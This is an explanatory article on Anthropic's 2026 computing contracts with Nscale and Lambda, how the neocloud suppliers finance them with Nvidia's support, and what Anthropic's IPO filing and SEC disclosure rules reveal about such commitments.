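# Anthropic's $80 billion of computing contracts with Lambda and Nscale, and what its IPO filing had to disclose

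## Background: stock listings, rented computing power and the timeline of the IPO

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, makes the Claude models. In late August 2026 the press reported that it had agreed to six-year contracts to rent computing capacity from two much smaller companies, Nscale of London for about $45 billion and Lambda of San Jose, California, for about $35 billion. The Nscale deal became public on 26 August, in reports such as TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* (2026). An unnamed source gave reporters the Lambda figure on 31 August, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Anthropic was then a private company and did not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders had little to check these figures against.

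Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires a company that does so to publish a long document about its business, finances and risks. Anthropic's became public on 26 October. In August, people could only guess what the public would learn from the filing that it could not learn from the press, but now they can check.

### Why an AI company rents computers years ahead

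Anthropic uses thousands of specialised chips in data centres to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. It needs more computing power for customers as sales rise. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn*, put revenue for the first half of 2026 at about fourteen times that of a year earlier.

Data centre capacity cannot grow that fast. A new data centre needs land, a power supply, cooling and chips that other buyers also want. Nscale's first chips under the contract will start running in late 2027, more than a year after the press reported the deal. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*, an AFP news agency report, attributed the Lambda deal to "fierce competition for advanced computing power". Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing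 capacity*, saw the Nscale deal as a sign of how important securing large sites has become as AI services grow.

A company that has reserved too little computing power can still rent more at short notice, but at a higher price. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Some of that capacity presumably served paying customers, so the loss can't be blamed on poor planning alone. Still, it helps explain why a fast-growing company would rather book early. The risk of booking early is that the customers may not come, and the company will still owe the rent if it can't leave the contract.

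### Neoclouds and the large cloud companies

Most companies that rent computing power rent it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Lambda and Nscale belong to a newer group of suppliers, called neoclouds, whose business is almost entirely renting out AI chips in data centres.

This matters to a customer mainly because of how data centres are funded. Google can pay for one from its advertising income and Microsoft from its software income, and both have many other tenants if one leaves. A neocloud usually has to raise the money from lenders and investors, and a signed contract with a well-known customer is one of the best things it can show them. TNW described Nscale as two years old, with $51 billion of contracted revenue against roughly $100 million booked in a recent quarter. The contracted figure, or backlog, includes a deal's full value from the day of signing, even though the supplier may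 not have built anything yet. The Business Index's *Two-Year-Old British Startup Nscale Lands $45 Billion Anthropic Compute Deal* (2026) also pointed to risks in the backlog. For Anthropic, the risk is that the capacity arrives late or that the supplier runs out of money before delivering it.

The large companies also compete with their customer. Google, for example, sells its own AI models. But neoclouds are not independent either. Nvidia, the chip maker, has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic, and Nscale is building a campus in Norway for Microsoft, one of its customers.

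### Commitment, debt and expense

The "$80 billion of contracts" in headlines refers to commitments, which are contractual promises to pay in future, rather than to debt. Suppose a café signs a contract in January with a bakery that has yet to build its oven. The bakery will deliver bread for a year from June, at $500 a month. On signing, the café has a commitment of $6,000, but it owes nothing yet and its profit is unchanged, because it has received no bread.

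By the end of June, the café has served the first month's bread. The $500 cost is an expense that lowers June's profit. If the café has not yet paid the bill, the $500 is also a debt on its balance sheet, the list of what a business owns and owes. The remaining commitment is $5,500. When the café pays the bill, the debt disappears and its cash falls by $500, but the expense stays in June. If the bakery never finishes its oven, the remaining commitment may lapse without becoming a debt or an expense.

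Like the café's $6,000, the sums reported in August are future payments. Suppliers such as Nscale count them in their backlog as future revenue. If a contract is a lease that gives a customer control of particular equipment, the customer records a liability for the future rent once the lease begins. Before then, even a very large commitment may barely appear on the balance sheet, and an investor has to look for it in the notes to the accounts.

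### What an IPO is, and what the public sees of it

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. Until then, the shares belong to founders, employees and investors the company has chosen, and the company largely decides what to tell them.

Before selling shares to the public, a company registers them on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which sets out the business, the accounts, the risks and the terms of the sale. The SEC does not recommend the shares, so buyers have to assess the information themselves. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator had approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus was accurate or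 adequate.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares depend on that information because they cannot outvote the people in charge. The seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the directors. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic has ordered too much computing power can sell, but has little hope of changing the policy.

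The SEC also lets a company submit a draft for review before the public can see it. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it. If the company then decides against a listing, its competitors will not have seen its accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced in a short notice on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, that this gave it the option of going public once the SEC had finished its review, and that it had not set a price or a number of shares. It published the notice under the SEC's Rule 135, which permits only a bare announcement at that stage. MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) noted that the draft's contents on investment risks would stay confidential for the time being, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* remarked on how little information there was.

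The company can keep its filing confidential at first, but it must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explained. A road show is the round of meetings in which a company and its banks present the shares to large investors.

For nearly five months, anyone who wanted to know what Anthropic owed or had promised had to piece it together. *Anthropic's S-1*, an attempt to do this by the investment site Augment, included a reported computing contract of $1.25 billion a month with xAI, the AI developer owned by SpaceX. SpaceX disclosed that contract in its own filing because it was going public too.

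Totals were even harder to establish. AFP counted at least $135 billion of computing deals that Anthropic had signed in 2026. TNW, looking back over a year, listed $50 billion with the data centre company Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX. Adding the Nscale and Lambda contracts brings that to $175 billion. Augment also listed a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business. These counts start at different dates and include different things, so they do not really contradict each other. All are far below the $895.4 billion of computing commitments that Rijo reported from the amended filing.

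Even single contracts could be hard to tell apart. Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026) quoted a Reuters report of 19 October that Nscale was in talks with Anthropic about a new deal, again worth about $45 billion. A day later The Business Index described a six-year, $45 billion deal as just signed. This could have been the August contract, whose terms it matched, or the new deal reported the day before. Without access to the documents, readers could not be sure whether Anthropic had promised Nscale $45 billion or was about to promise it $90 billion in total.

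### The timeline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft S-1 to the SEC |
| 26 August | The press reports the Nscale contract |
| 31 August | The press reports the Lambda contract |
| Mid-September | The press reports that Anthropic has chosen the Nasdaq exchange |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly |
| 2 November | First amendment, with third-quarter results |
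| 10 November | Second amendment, with a price range; the road show begins |
| 17 November | Third amendment |
| 18 November | The SEC declares the registration effective; Anthropic sets the price at $83 a share |
| 19 November | Trading begins |
| 20 November | The sale closes |

The listing came later than most people expected. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described a mid-August listing as possible if Anthropic kept to SpaceX's pace. In September, Business Insider reported that Anthropic had chosen Nasdaq, and two Chinese news sites repeated the report in 华尔街见闻's *报道：Anthropic选择在纳斯达克IPO* and 凤凰网's *Anthropic被曝选定纳斯达克，目标10月上市* (2026). The second article gave October as the target but added that the timing might change, and the listing came in November. Anthropic did not file publicly until 26 October, so the 15-day rule alone ruled out a road show before 10 November,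 the day Anthropic (2026) announced that the road show had begun. As Dina noted, The Wall Street Journal reported on the day of the public filing that the listing was expected in the week of 16 November, and it took place that week.

The prospectus of 26 October left third-quarter revenue blank. Its most recent full quarter was the second, in which Anthropic had made its first operating profit. The amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results, which showed slower growth and a return to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the company had listed in October as planned, investors might well have had to decide based on the better-looking second-quarter figures.

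Such amendments are routine. A prospectus remains preliminary until the SEC declares the registration effective, and Anthropic warned on the cover that the information was incomplete and might change. The October version left the price and number of shares blank. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept those terms and reported that Nasdaq had approved the listing.

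Demand was stronger than the price range had implied. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. According to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May. Only SpaceX had gone public at a higher valuation, $1.77 trillion in June, but Anthropic raised more money.

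By the time the sale closed, the banks that handled it had also used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Alongside the public sale, seven companies bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All seven make chips or rent out computing capacity, so Anthropic may spend part of their investment on orders from them. Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion from the two sales before fees. That is more than the combined value of the Nscale and Lambda contracts, though they are a small part of what the company has ordered.

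## The Nscale and Lambda contracts

In both contracts, Anthropic rents several hundred megawatts of Nvidia chips from a neocloud for six years, but the public knows much more about the Nscale contract. Nscale was preparing its own stock market listing and described its largest customer in an SEC filing. Lambda is a private company, and most of the public information about its contract comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The rest comes from Hut 8, the site's developer, which did not name its tenant.

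| Term | Nscale contract | Origin | Lambda contract | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Anthropic | Nscale's IPO filing | Anthropic | Anonymous sources |
| Price | Up to $44.6 billion | Nscale's IPO filing | $35 billion | Anonymous sources |
| Length | Six years | Anonymous sources | Six years | Anonymous source |
| Capacity | About 460 MW | Press reports | About 350 MW (700 MW in one report) | Press reports |
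| Site | First of three buildings at the Monarch campus, West Virginia | Press reports | Nueces County, Texas | Anonymous source |
| Who controls the site | Nscale | Nscale's announcement | Nvidia, on a 15-year lease from Hut 8 | Hut 8 for the lease, anonymous sources for Nvidia's name |
| Start | Late 2027 | Press reports | Between mid-2027 and mid-2028 | Hut 8's timetable for the site |

### Anthropic's building at Monarch

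In August, people familiar with the Nscale deal told reporters that the customer was Anthropic and the price was $45 billion. Aker, a Norwegian investment company that owns part of Nscale, confirmed a contract of that size in a regulatory notice, but Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* pointed out that the customer's name still came from a Reuters source. Nscale named Anthropic in the S-1 it filed on 18 September. The filing lists a series of agreements with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also described large obligations to Nscale in its own prospectus, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026).

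"Up to" makes the $44.6 billion a maximum. Anthropic could end up paying less, for example if Nscale delivers less capacity than it planned.

The Monarch campus covers up to 2,250 acres in Mason County, West Virginia. Nscale (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring the site by buying its owner, American Intelligence & Power Corporation. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Monarch will run entirely on its own power plant. Nscale therefore avoids the wait for a grid connection, which delays many data centres, but it has to finish a power plant as well as a data centre before Anthropic can use any chips there.

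Anthropic's 460 megawatts are about a third of the 1.35 gigawatts that Nscale plans for Monarch's three buildings. TNW cited an estimate that Anthropic's share is about as much power as 345,000 American homes use. Nscale will fill the building with Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips.

Microsoft was the first prospective customer. In March Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts, the planned campus's entire capacity. A letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to withdraw, and Microsoft did so in the summer. Google also declined the capacity, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). TechFeed, a Japanese site, cited a Semafor report that attributed the decisions to Microsoft's review of its data centre portfolio and Google's review of its investment plans.

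It is hard to know how much to infer from this. Both companies build data centres themselves and have other ways to get capacity, so a site can be wrong for them and still suit Anthropic, which was short of computing power. But they know better than almost anyone what such a site should cost and how long it takes to build. They would also be the obvious replacements if Anthropic ever gave up the building, and they have already turned it down.

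The $45 billion deal that Nscale and Anthropic were discussing in October looks like a separate contract. Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026) described a new 460-megawatt facility at Monarch. Nscale does not seem to have signed the deal by mid-November. Its total of active and signed contracts rose only from $103.4 billion at the end of August to $105.8 billion in an amended filing of 12 November, and the deal would have taken the August total to nearly $150 billion.

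### How Nscale will pay for the building

Nscale grew out of an Australian cryptocurrency miner, Arkon Energy, and took its current name in May 2024. Its revenue was $33.0 million in 2025 and $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, when it lost $1.02 billion. Rijo also reports direct costs of $189.6 million for those six months, so Nscale spent more on providing its services than customers paid for them, even before depreciation on its chips.

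Nscale's revenue has grown since then. Dina (2026), in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, reported preliminary revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months, which puts the third quarter at about $167 million. At full use, Anthropic's contract would bring in about $7.4 billion a year, eleven times the third quarter's annualized revenue.

Very little of the $103.4 billion was producing revenue yet. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) reported that only $2.6 billion was active at the end of August. By 12 November this had grown to $6.4 billion, or 6% of the total. Similarly, Deutscher counted 25,000 chips in place, compared with 461,000 active or under contract. The Information criticized Nscale's IPO pitch on these grounds in an article headlined *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch*.

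The total also depends on few customers. Anthropic accounts for up to 43% of it, and Anthropic and Microsoft together account for up to $88.4 billion, or 85%. Microsoft left Monarch but rents capacity from Nscale elsewhere. The total was $51 billion a month before the Anthropic contract became public, so Anthropic supplied most of the growth that Nscale could show investors in its listing.

Nscale told those investors that its contracts could bring in about $18.1 billion a year, with an adjusted profit of about $13.6 billion. It called these numbers illustrative, and according to TechFeed, they assume that every contract runs as signed. At the time, Nscale had not disclosed how much of the contract value depended on construction milestones or available capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*.

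The biggest condition may be financing. Nscale said in September that nobody had yet committed money for the Anthropic build. In the November amendment, it said the Anthropic campus would need at least $30 billion more. Dobler (2026) reports in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* that the prospectus also shows a need for additional financing in 2027, when the first chips at Monarch should start running.

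Nscale's debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September, but much of this money is for sites other than the Anthropic campus. About $3 billion of loans that Nscale announced will equip sites in Ward County, Texas, and Madison, North Carolina. The stock market listing will not cover the shortfall either, since Nscale reportedly hoped to raise up to $3 billion, a tenth of what the campus still needs.

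So Nscale will have to borrow with its Anthropic contract as the main security. Lenders will want to know whether Anthropic can pay until 2033, which they can judge partly from its accounts now that these are public. Anthropic's listing may therefore have helped Nscale to finance the building, although there are no reports that Anthropic handed over any of the proceeds for this purpose.

### The Lambda contract, from the land to the chips

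The Lambda contract involves four companies, and each has a contract with the next.

**Hut 8 builds the data centre.** Hut 8 used to mine cryptocurrency and now develops AI data centres. Its Beacon Point campus is in Nueces County, Texas, where it has an agreement with the utility AEP Texas for 1,000 megawatts of power. In May Hut 8 (2026) announced a lease for 352 megawatts with a tenant it described only as "high-investment-grade", meaning that rating agencies consider it very unlikely to default. The 15-year lease is worth at least $9.8 billion, or up to $25.1 billion if the tenant uses all three five-year extensions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). In July the same tenant leased another 352 megawatts for 15 years, also for $9.8 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

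**Nvidia holds the lease**, the Wall Street Journal reported on 31 August, citing people familiar with the matter. Hut 8 did not disclose this. 董 summarised the report in Chinese in *英伟达当“红娘”，Anthropic与“AI云”Lamda达成350亿美元“算力协议*. The description fits because Nvidia is one of the few companies with both the credit rating and a reason to want a campus that Hut 8 is building to Nvidia's reference design.

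The May lease is "triple-net", so the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Particle.news' *Hut 8 Signs $9.8 Billion, 15-Year AI Data Center Lease in Texas* reported that the lease is also "take-or-pay", which means the tenant owes the rent even if it leaves the building empty.

Lambda buys the chips from Nvidia, installs them and runs the computers. Because Nvidia already has the building, Lambda could win the contract without finding its own site. Nobody has disclosed what Lambda pays Nvidia for the space.

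**Anthropic rents the finished computers.** It pays Lambda $35 billion over six years, according to the people who spoke to reporters.

These reports differ on how much capacity Anthropic gets. Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) gave roughly 350 megawatts. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보*, a Korean summary of the Journal's report, gave 700. The figures probably differ because one lease is for 350 megawatts and the two leases total 700. The lower figure is more plausible, because at 700 megawatts Anthropic would be paying Lambda about half as much per megawatt as it pays Nscale in a contract of the same length from the same month.

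If the contract covers only one of the leases, the delivery date depends on which one. Hut 8 expects power at the site in early 2027 and the first data hall under the May lease in the third quarter of that year. The halls under the July lease should follow by the second quarter of 2028, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease*. 董 wrote that Nvidia had secured the capacity for Lambda a few weeks before the end of August, which suggests the July lease. In that case, Anthropic may have to wait until 2028 for much of the Texas capacity, some months after the first chips in West Virginia.

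### Nvidia's credit support

Nvidia is part of this arrangement because Hut 8's lenders make it difficult for Lambda to rent the building from Hut 8 directly. A developer borrows most of the cost of a data centre and repays the loan from the rent, so the lender wants to be confident that the tenant will still be paying in ten or fifteen years.

Lambda would not have given lenders much confidence. It was in talks to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, according to 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026), so the Anthropic contract was worth almost three times as much as the company. Anthropic did not have an investment-grade credit rating. Because Nvidia signed the lease, the lender can rely on Nvidia's credit for the rent instead of theirs, and Hut 8 can borrow more or borrow more cheaply. This is a form of credit support, in which a stronger company's guarantee, lease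 or loan lets a weaker one finance a project.

Google has similarly given financial guarantees that helped Hut 8 borrow to develop other data centres for Anthropic. Those will use Google's own AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's. Both chip makers are thus using their credit to support Hut 8's projects for Anthropic, each to get its own chips installed.

In July Nvidia turned the idea into a programme, offering credit support to Lambda and other neoclouds in return for a share of their cloud revenue. This lets Nvidia sell more chips without spending much cash at the start, and earn something from them afterwards. The Journal reported in the same article that Nvidia has since paused some of the programme's deals, but the reason is unclear. It is also unclear whether the Texas site is part of the programme, and therefore whether Lambda has to share what Anthropic pays it there.

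A pause would probably not undo the Texas lease, because Nvidia has already signed it and owes Hut 8 the rent. It would do more harm to neoclouds that still need a building or a loan.

Nscale is closer to that position, though Nvidia has supported it differently. Nscale controls the Monarch site, so there is no lease for Nvidia to take over. Nvidia has instead committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion that Nscale agreed to raise in September through convertible notes, a kind of debt the holder can turn into shares. The first filing had mentioned only $1 billion from Nvidia. The money helps, but it does not make Nvidia responsible for Nscale's other debts, so a bank lending for the Anthropic building would still be relying on Nscale and Anthropic.

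### The price per megawatt

Dividing each price by the years and the megawatts gives the cost of one megawatt of capacity for one year:

- Nscale: $45 billion ÷ (6 years × 460 MW) = about $16.3 million
- Lambda: $35 billion ÷ (6 years × 350 MW) = about $16.7 million

Once both sites are in full use, Anthropic would pay about $7.5 billion a year to Nscale and $5.8 billion to Lambda, or $13.3 billion together. Nscale's price falls to $16.2 million when calculated from its more exact figure of $44.6 billion.

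These rough numbers assume that Anthropic has all the capacity throughout the contract, pays the same amount each year, and takes everything the contract allows. But data centres usually open hall by hall. If Nscale's capacity came on steadily over the first year and the contract still ended after six, Anthropic would get the equivalent of five and a half years at full capacity, and the price would rise to about $17.8 million.

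The two megawatt figures may also measure different things. Hut 8's 352 megawatts are IT capacity, the power for the computers alone. If the 460 megawatts at Monarch included cooling and other equipment, and these used a fifth of the power, Nscale's price per megawatt of computers would be about $20.4 million, and the close match between the two prices could be partly a coincidence.

Still, the prices are close enough to suggest a rough going rate for large blocks of new Nvidia capacity in August 2026. Nvidia's rent to Hut 8 for the building averages about $1.9 million per megawatt-year, or 11% of what Anthropic pays Lambda. The other 89% has to cover the chips, electricity, staff, interest on Lambda's loans, anything else Lambda owes Nvidia, and Lambda's profit.

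TNW's figures for Monarch allow a similar estimate. The full campus and its power plant will cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to planning documents. Anthropic's third would then cost about $24 billion, including about $16 billion for chips. At $7.4 billion a year, Anthropic's payments would reach $24 billion after a little more than three years.

Nscale would have less to spare if all of the $30 billion it still needs is for Anthropic's building. Four years of payments would then only cover construction. The last two years would leave about $14.6 billion for fuel, staff, interest and profit, or $2.4 billion a year over the six-year contract. Interest alone could use that up at first, since 8% of $30 billion is also $2.4 billion a year. Nscale would be counting on paying down the loan quickly and on the value of what remains in 2033. The chips will be several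 generations old by then, but the building and the power plant should last much longer than six years.

Anthropic agreed in 2026 on what it will pay for computing in 2033. It will overpay in the later years if new chips make computing much cheaper, but the contracts may be a bargain if computing stays scarce.

### Who loses if something goes wrong

**If a site opens late,** Nscale would miss out on about $620 million of revenue for each month of delay, and Lambda about $490 million, while both would still pay interest on what they had borrowed. Anthropic would probably not pay for capacity it had not received, but it would need to find other computers to serve its customers. Renting them at short notice was already expensive in the third quarter.

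In Texas, the cost of a delay to Nvidia would depend largely on who caused it. If Hut 8 finished late, Nvidia's rent would presumably start late too, but if Hut 8 finished on time and Lambda could not get or pay for the chips, Nvidia would owe rent on an empty building.

**A supplier fails.** A failure would hurt Anthropic most next year, with Monarch half built. Anthropic would have lost a year or more, and the site would need a new owner with tens of billions of dollars. A failure after the opening would be easier to manage. Lenders who took over the building would want to keep its only tenant, and Anthropic could keep using the chips, perhaps after hard bargaining over the price.

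Anthropic has better protection at Beacon Point, because Lambda's failure would not end Nvidia's lease. Nvidia could bring in another company to run the site and would have good reason to do so quickly. Lambda's lenders could have a claim on the chips, which might complicate the handover.

**If Anthropic cannot pay,** Nscale would lose up to 43% of its contracts and have a very large building to fill when other AI companies might also be in trouble, so it would probably have to accept a lower rent. Lambda would lose $5.8 billion a year in revenue, and a company of its size probably could not survive this without help. Hut 8 would be the safest of the suppliers because Nvidia would still owe it the rent.

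Nvidia faces a risk even if Anthropic pays every bill, because Nvidia's lease lasts nine years longer than Anthropic's contract. If the rent rises 3% a year, as Particle.news reported, Nvidia would owe about $3.4 billion in the first six years of the 352-megawatt lease and about $6.4 billion in the remaining nine. If Anthropic left in year six, Nvidia and Lambda would need to find a new customer for an ageing data centre, or Nvidia would have to pay the rent itself.

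### Are the deals circular?

Slashdot jokingly filed its item on the Lambda contract under "circular-deals dept." The complaint is that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, Lambda and Nscale. Anthropic pays Lambda and Nscale for computing power, and they use that money, along with Nvidia's, to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia books the sales as revenue, and they make demand for its chips look strong, which raises the value of Nvidia and of the companies it has invested in. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the demand would exist without Nvidia's help.

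金融界 described the same mechanism without criticizing it, writing that Nvidia uses its financial resources to widen access to computing, which should increase demand for its technology. According to Deutscher, Nscale is also taking a stake in a customer, the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, which has agreed to rent up to 100,000 chips from it.

In defence of the deals, companies have long helped customers to buy their products. Carmakers lend money to car buyers, and those sales are still real. Nvidia's contribution is also small compared with the purchases. Its $2 billion for Nscale is about an eighth of the estimated $16 billion of chips in Anthropic's building, and Nscale may spend that money on other things. Most of the money has to come from lenders, who will expect repayment, and ultimately from people and companies that pay to use Claude. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first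 half of 2026 did not come from Nvidia's investments.

Nvidia's shares in Nscale will carry no votes, and Nscale wrote in its filing that Nvidia does not have to give it "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". These terms make the investment look less like a disguised discount, but Nscale is also warning its shareholders that the investment does not guarantee it a supply of Nvidia's chips.

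The charge is more convincing for the Texas site. If chips cost as much per megawatt there as at Monarch, Lambda will need about $12 billion of them for 350 megawatts. Nvidia has taken on $9.8 billion of rent to make that sale possible. It expects to recover at least some of this from Lambda, which will pay with money from Anthropic. Anthropic will use the chips and the building, but Nvidia now carries a risk that a chip seller would normally leave to the buyer and its bank.

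Whether this is harmful depends mostly on how much Anthropic's customers spend. If they keep spending, their money pays for the chips, the rent and the interest, and Nvidia's help will have sped up construction that would have happened anyway. If they spend much less, Nvidia could at once see its stakes in all three companies lose value, owe rent on an unused data centre and receive fewer chip orders. Treating Nvidia's sales, Lambda's contracts and Nscale's backlog as three separate signs of demand counts many of the same Anthropic dollars three times.

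Nvidia may also become less willing to help. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its amendment. Dina cited a report in The Information that investors and founders expected Nvidia to slow its dealmaking, and that deals at Nscale depended on Nvidia keeping up its pace. If Nvidia pulled back, Anthropic's contract with Nscale would remain in force, but Nscale would have to raise more of the $30 billion from lenders that, unlike Nvidia, would not gain chip sales by helping it.

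## What securities law makes a company disclose about its contracts

Securities law requires a company to explain a good deal about its future payments, but rarely to name who will receive them. Commentators expected Anthropic's prospectus to fill the gaps in public knowledge of its computing contracts. AllMind, for example, wrote in September that the prospectus "has to settle" how Anthropic would finance more than $180 billion of computing commitments.

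The main rules are in Regulation S-K, which covers the parts of a registration statement outside the financial statements (*Standard Instructions For Filing Forms Under Securities Act Of 1933*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2025). The financial statements follow accounting standards. The Nscale contract is a good test case for these rules because its basic terms are public. It is worth up to $44.6 billion over six years, starting in late 2027.

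### Materiality

Regulation S-K's main requirements for a computing contract depend on whether something is material, although most of the regulation's specific requirements apply even when the information is unimportant to investors. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts use the same test for decisions to buy or sell shares. The case is still the starting point, and Atkins (2026) cited it in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* when announcing a review of the regulation in January.

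The test has no fixed percentage. Accountants often start with 5% of some figure in the accounts, though SEC staff have warned since 1999 against relying on that alone. The choice of figure matters greatly for the Nscale contract. The contract is 5% of the $895.4 billion of computing commitments in Anthropic's amended filing, but a full year of it would cost about $7.4 billion, almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

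A sum of $44.6 billion is almost certainly large enough to matter, but the company also has to apply the test to each detail, which is harder. The amount and the dates matter to anyone estimating Anthropic's costs. The hourly price of a chip probably matters less once the total is known. The importance of the supplier's name is somewhere in between. It would hardly matter if any cloud company could provide the same capacity, but Nscale still has to raise at least $30 billion for the site, and a reasonable investor might well want to know that.

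Four items of Regulation S-K apply most directly to a contract like this:

| Rule | What the public is sure to get | What depends on the company's judgement | What the company may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 303 (cash needs and trends) | Material cash needs, with the type of obligation and the period | How finely to divide the totals | Supplier names and the terms of single contracts, if immaterial |
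| Item 105 (risk factors) | The material risks, under descriptive headings | Which risks are material, and whether to give numbers | Names and amounts, if the warning is not misleading without them |
| Item 404 (related persons) | Deals above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest | Whether the interest is material | Deals with unrelated suppliers |
| Item 601(b)(10) (contracts as exhibits) | The text of material contracts outside the ordinary course of business, and of some within it | Whether the company "substantially" depends on a contract | Immaterial terms that it keeps confidential, often including unit prices |

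### Item 303: cash needs and trends

Item 303 governs the "Management's Discussion and Analysis" section of a prospectus. The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) set the item's current wording. The company has to analyse whether it can obtain enough cash for the next 12 months and, separately, for the years after that. The analysis should cover material payments under known contracts, and must give the type of obligation and the relevant period. The company also has to describe, in general terms, what the money is for, and say where it expects to get it.

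AllMind was therefore right that the filing had to discuss financing. But a company can often meet this requirement in a few sentences about its cash, its revenue and its plans to borrow or sell shares.

Anthropic's payments to Nscale should start in late 2027, so unless Anthropic pays a deposit sooner, they belong in the long-term part of the analysis, where they may appear only as part of a total. A company could report its commitments for cloud services as one amount for the next 12 months and another for later years. That would give a type of obligation and a period, and Item 303 has no general requirement to list the contracts behind each total.

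A company may have to disclose a contract even if it is not yet on its balance sheet. An instruction to Item 303 covers commitments to outside parties, including conditional ones, if they are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. It can therefore apply to a contract worth "up to" a certain amount, whose final cost depends on what the supplier delivers.

Item 303 also covers known trends, and requires a company to disclose any events it knows of that are reasonably likely to materially change the relationship between its costs and revenue. A new bill of $7.4 billion a year could be such an event, but that depends largely on management's own forecast. If the company expects the new capacity to bring in revenue at the usual rate, the bill might not count.

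A company describes its material cash requirements as of the end of its latest fiscal period, which in Anthropic's October prospectus was 30 June. That description might not have covered the Nscale contract, which became public in August. But the duty to identify known commitments that affect the company's cash has no such cut-off, and leaving out a new $44.6 billion commitment could have made the older figures misleading.

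### The table that the SEC abolished

Until 2021, most public companies had to put their contractual obligations in a table. The table divided five types of obligation, including leases and purchases, by when payment was due: in under one year, one to three years, three to five years, or more than five years. The SEC introduced it in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, so that investors could find these obligations in one place.

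If Anthropic's payments to Nscale were spread evenly over six years from 1 October 2027, a table dated 30 September 2026 would have divided them like this:

| Under 1 year | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $14.9 billion | $14.9 billion | $14.9 billion |

The table combined all obligations of the same type, so a reader would not have seen these numbers separately. The old rule would have shown when Anthropic's payments were due, which helps readers judge whether it can afford them, but it would not have revealed the Nscale contract either.

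Companies complained to the SEC about the work of compiling the table. It had no materiality threshold, so they had to collect small contracts along with large ones, and one multinational had to go through hundreds of subsidiaries. The SEC also reasoned that the financial statements already contained most of the information, in a form that software could extract.

Investors who wanted to keep the table said it was most useful in a crisis, when they needed to see quickly how much cash a company had committed to pay and when it was due. They also pointed out that it did not fully duplicate the accounts. The SEC agreed that removing the table could lose some information, and acknowledged that companies did not already have to assess certain purchase obligations for their financial statements. A contract for computing services can be such an obligation.

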